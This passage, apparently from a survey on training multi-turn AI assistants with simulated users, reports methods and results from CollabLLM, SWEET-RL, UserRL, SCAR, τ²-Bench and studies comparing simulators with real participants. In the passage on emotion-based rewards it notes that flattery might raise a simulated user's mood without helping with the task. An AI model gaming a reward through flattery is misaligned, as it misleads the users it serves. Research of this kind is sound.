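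Rewarding each reply on its own gives faster feedback but discourages the assistant from asking questions. A question doesn't complete any of the task, so a judge that scores only that reply will usually rate a full answer higher.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by what happens after it. The program simulates the next few turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and averages the scores of the resulting conversations:

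conversation score = task success − length penalty + engagement rating

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A judging model rates engagement between 0 and 1.

In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave complete code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another reply first asked about the user's preferences. A judge of helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero for task success on that turn alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the program simulated two or three more turns, the question scored much higher than the code.

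The researchers trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B this way. These are the results for one that kept learning from new simulated conversations:

| Assistant | Similarity to target document | Code tasks passed | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original model, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

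On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also did so on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

In a user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people took 10.4% less time than with the original model. They took longest with the model that had only been told to ask questions, and one complained that it kept repeating them. CollabLLM also sometimes asked for information people had already given.

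### A critic that knows the answer

Simulating several futures for every reply takes a lot of computation. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a critic to score single turns. In its programming task, the assistant gets a vague description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds with a simulated colleague to find out the details. The reward is 1 if the final function passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

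The critic receives the reference solution, which the assistant never sees. If the solution has a special rule for empty lists, for example, the critic can recognise a question about empty lists as useful long before the tests run. It learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one of which ended with a higher reward. Training adjusts its turn scores until their totals predict which conversation did better, using essentially the same formula that MARS-RA uses to compare robots. The program then samples 16 possible replies at each turn, and the assistant learns to prefer those the critic ranks in the upper half. These are the success rates on new tasks, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B:

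| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Copying successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Comparing whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Without the reference solution, using the critic worked worse than using no critic. The critic also needed a lot of data, and with only 3,000 training examples, comparing whole conversations worked better. The method therefore suits tasks that have a reference solution, which a task like writing a personal statement lacks.

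### Credit for single turns

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on tasks such as planning a trip around a user's preferences. Their programs reward progress during the conversation rather than only at the end. When the researchers used these rewards directly as credit for each turn, training quickly collapsed. In a game where the assistant guesses what the user is thinking of, for example, a question that narrows down the options earns 0.

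They then compared ways of dividing credit between turns and of scoring whole conversations. These are the average results over eight tasks for two sizes of model:

| Credit for each turn | Conversation score | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Sum of rewards | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Equal | Discounted sum | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Based on later rewards | Discounted sum | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| At least half credit for every turn | Discounted sum | 0.515 | 0.534 |

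Discounting the conversation score, which favours early progress, helped both models, but trying to distinguish between turns did not. Qian and colleagues point out that their simple rules can't distinguish an insightful question from an irrelevant one when both earn 0.

Several methods from 2026 use a simulated user to assess individual replies. *EIBench* (2026) trains assistants to manage a user's emotions. Its simulator updates the user's emotional state after every reply, and the change is used as the reward for that turn. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines the final task reward with credit for each message based on the user's next reaction. *MIMESIS* (2026) rewards whole conversations and uses the simulator's thoughts and reactions to write coaching notes on single replies.

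Without discounting, rewarding changes in the user's mood works like potential-based shaping, so the assistant can't gain by repeatedly upsetting and soothing the user. But the final mood becomes part of the objective, and flattery might improve that mood without helping with the task.

### Splitting a score over the text

The same credit problem occurs within a single reply. A reward model, which predicts how people would rate a reply, usually scores only the finished text. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides that score among words, phrases or sentences according to their Shapley values. To estimate what a phrase adds, the program blanks out different combinations of the other phrases and scores what is left. In one film review, the word "moving" received a credit of 4.0, while the words describing scenes as disturbing to sit through received mostly negative credit.

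As in return redistribution generally, the credits add up to the original score. On summaries, the trained model averaged 4.35, compared with 1.60 when the reward came only at the end. A judging model chose its summaries 61% of the time. The gain was smaller for following instructions, where the score was 7.31 compared with 6.93.

Computing exact Shapley values for a reply with 20 phrases would require about a million scores. Cao and colleagues use an approximation whose computation grows with the square of the number of parts. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) still describes Shapley-style credit as computationally demanding for long texts. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) applies Shapley values to sets of alternative answers instead of parts of one answer.

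SCAR also needs a reward model that can judge incomplete text, so it can't use a test that checks only the final answer. If SCAR were applied to a whole conversation and blanked out the assistant's question but kept the user's answer, the final reply would look just as good, and the question would get almost no credit. As in the locked-door example, a fair comparison requires predicting what the person would have done without the question.

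### When the user has to act

In technical support, the user may have to act as well as talk, because only they can operate some of the controls. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates phone customers who need a fault fixed. The assistant can change settings on the customer's account, but only the customer can do things like turn off aeroplane mode. Success depends only on the final state, such as whether mobile data works.

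The researchers also let the assistant control both the account and the phone. When it had to guide a user instead, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower, at 34%, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower, at 42%. Both models' success rates fell close to zero when they had to guide a user through more than seven actions. These results are from June 2025, and having to guide a user may lower newer models' success rates less.

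The simulated user's mistakes caused some failures, but probably not most of the drop. In 6% of the 50 conversations checked, the simulator made a mistake that ruined the task. Assistants also tended to do worse when the simulated user was a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming than when it was an office worker who used a phone every day.

### Simulated users and real people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested directly whether training an assistant with simulated users helps real users. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators and gave each copy one score at the end of each conversation. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real users had written to chatbots, much like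 the human models in Overcooked that copy people's recorded moves.

In the user study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. On each turn, they saw replies from two assistants and chose one:

| Comparison | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against the original | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages, against the original | 58.1% |
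| Trained with the simulator based on real messages, against role-play | 57.3% |

In simulation, role-play training raised the assistant's score with its own training partner from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the simulator based on real messages, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. Using a larger model for role-play didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using the largest model with the real messages did. A later paper, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), also reports that assistants meet more checklist requirements after training with its specially trained simulator than with a prompted one.

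CollabLLM also used a role-playing model as its simulator, yet people preferred the resulting assistant. The reward may explain the difference, since CollabLLM's included length and engagement. The rating method may also matter, because CollabLLM's users rated whole conversations, while Suh and colleagues asked people to choose between single replies, which could put a reply that asks a useful question at a disadvantage.

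Simulators also affect how capable an assistant appears in tests. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The same assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the tasks easier, probably because they gave more information at the start and were more cooperative. People's messages were short in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer.

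The study also found that the final-state reward often didn't match participants' judgments. Participants considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that got a reward of 0, and failed or only partly successful in 33% of those that got a reward of 1. Neither measure is fully reliable, because a customer can't see the database and may not notice a wrong booking, and the reward is the same for a completed task and a correct refusal.

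*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 18 retail tasks, an assistant's success rate with a simulated user was too low on some tasks and too high on others, compared with its success rate with American participants. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded in 31% of attempts with the participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39% of the time with the participants. Selection may explain part of the first gap, since the researchers chose those tasks because five simulated attempts had failed, and some would probably have succeeded on another try.

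The simulator was also more accurate for some people than others. The average gap between simulated and real success was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant also succeeded less often with the second group, 39% of the time compared with 51%.

Real people can also make a task easier. When Qian and colleagues tested their assistants in the guessing game, the 4B model's success rate rose from 61% with the simulated user to 78% with people. The simulated user had mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. An assistant trained for customer service may instead meet people who cooperate less than its simulated user. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the study with 451 people, recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then checking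 the results with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.
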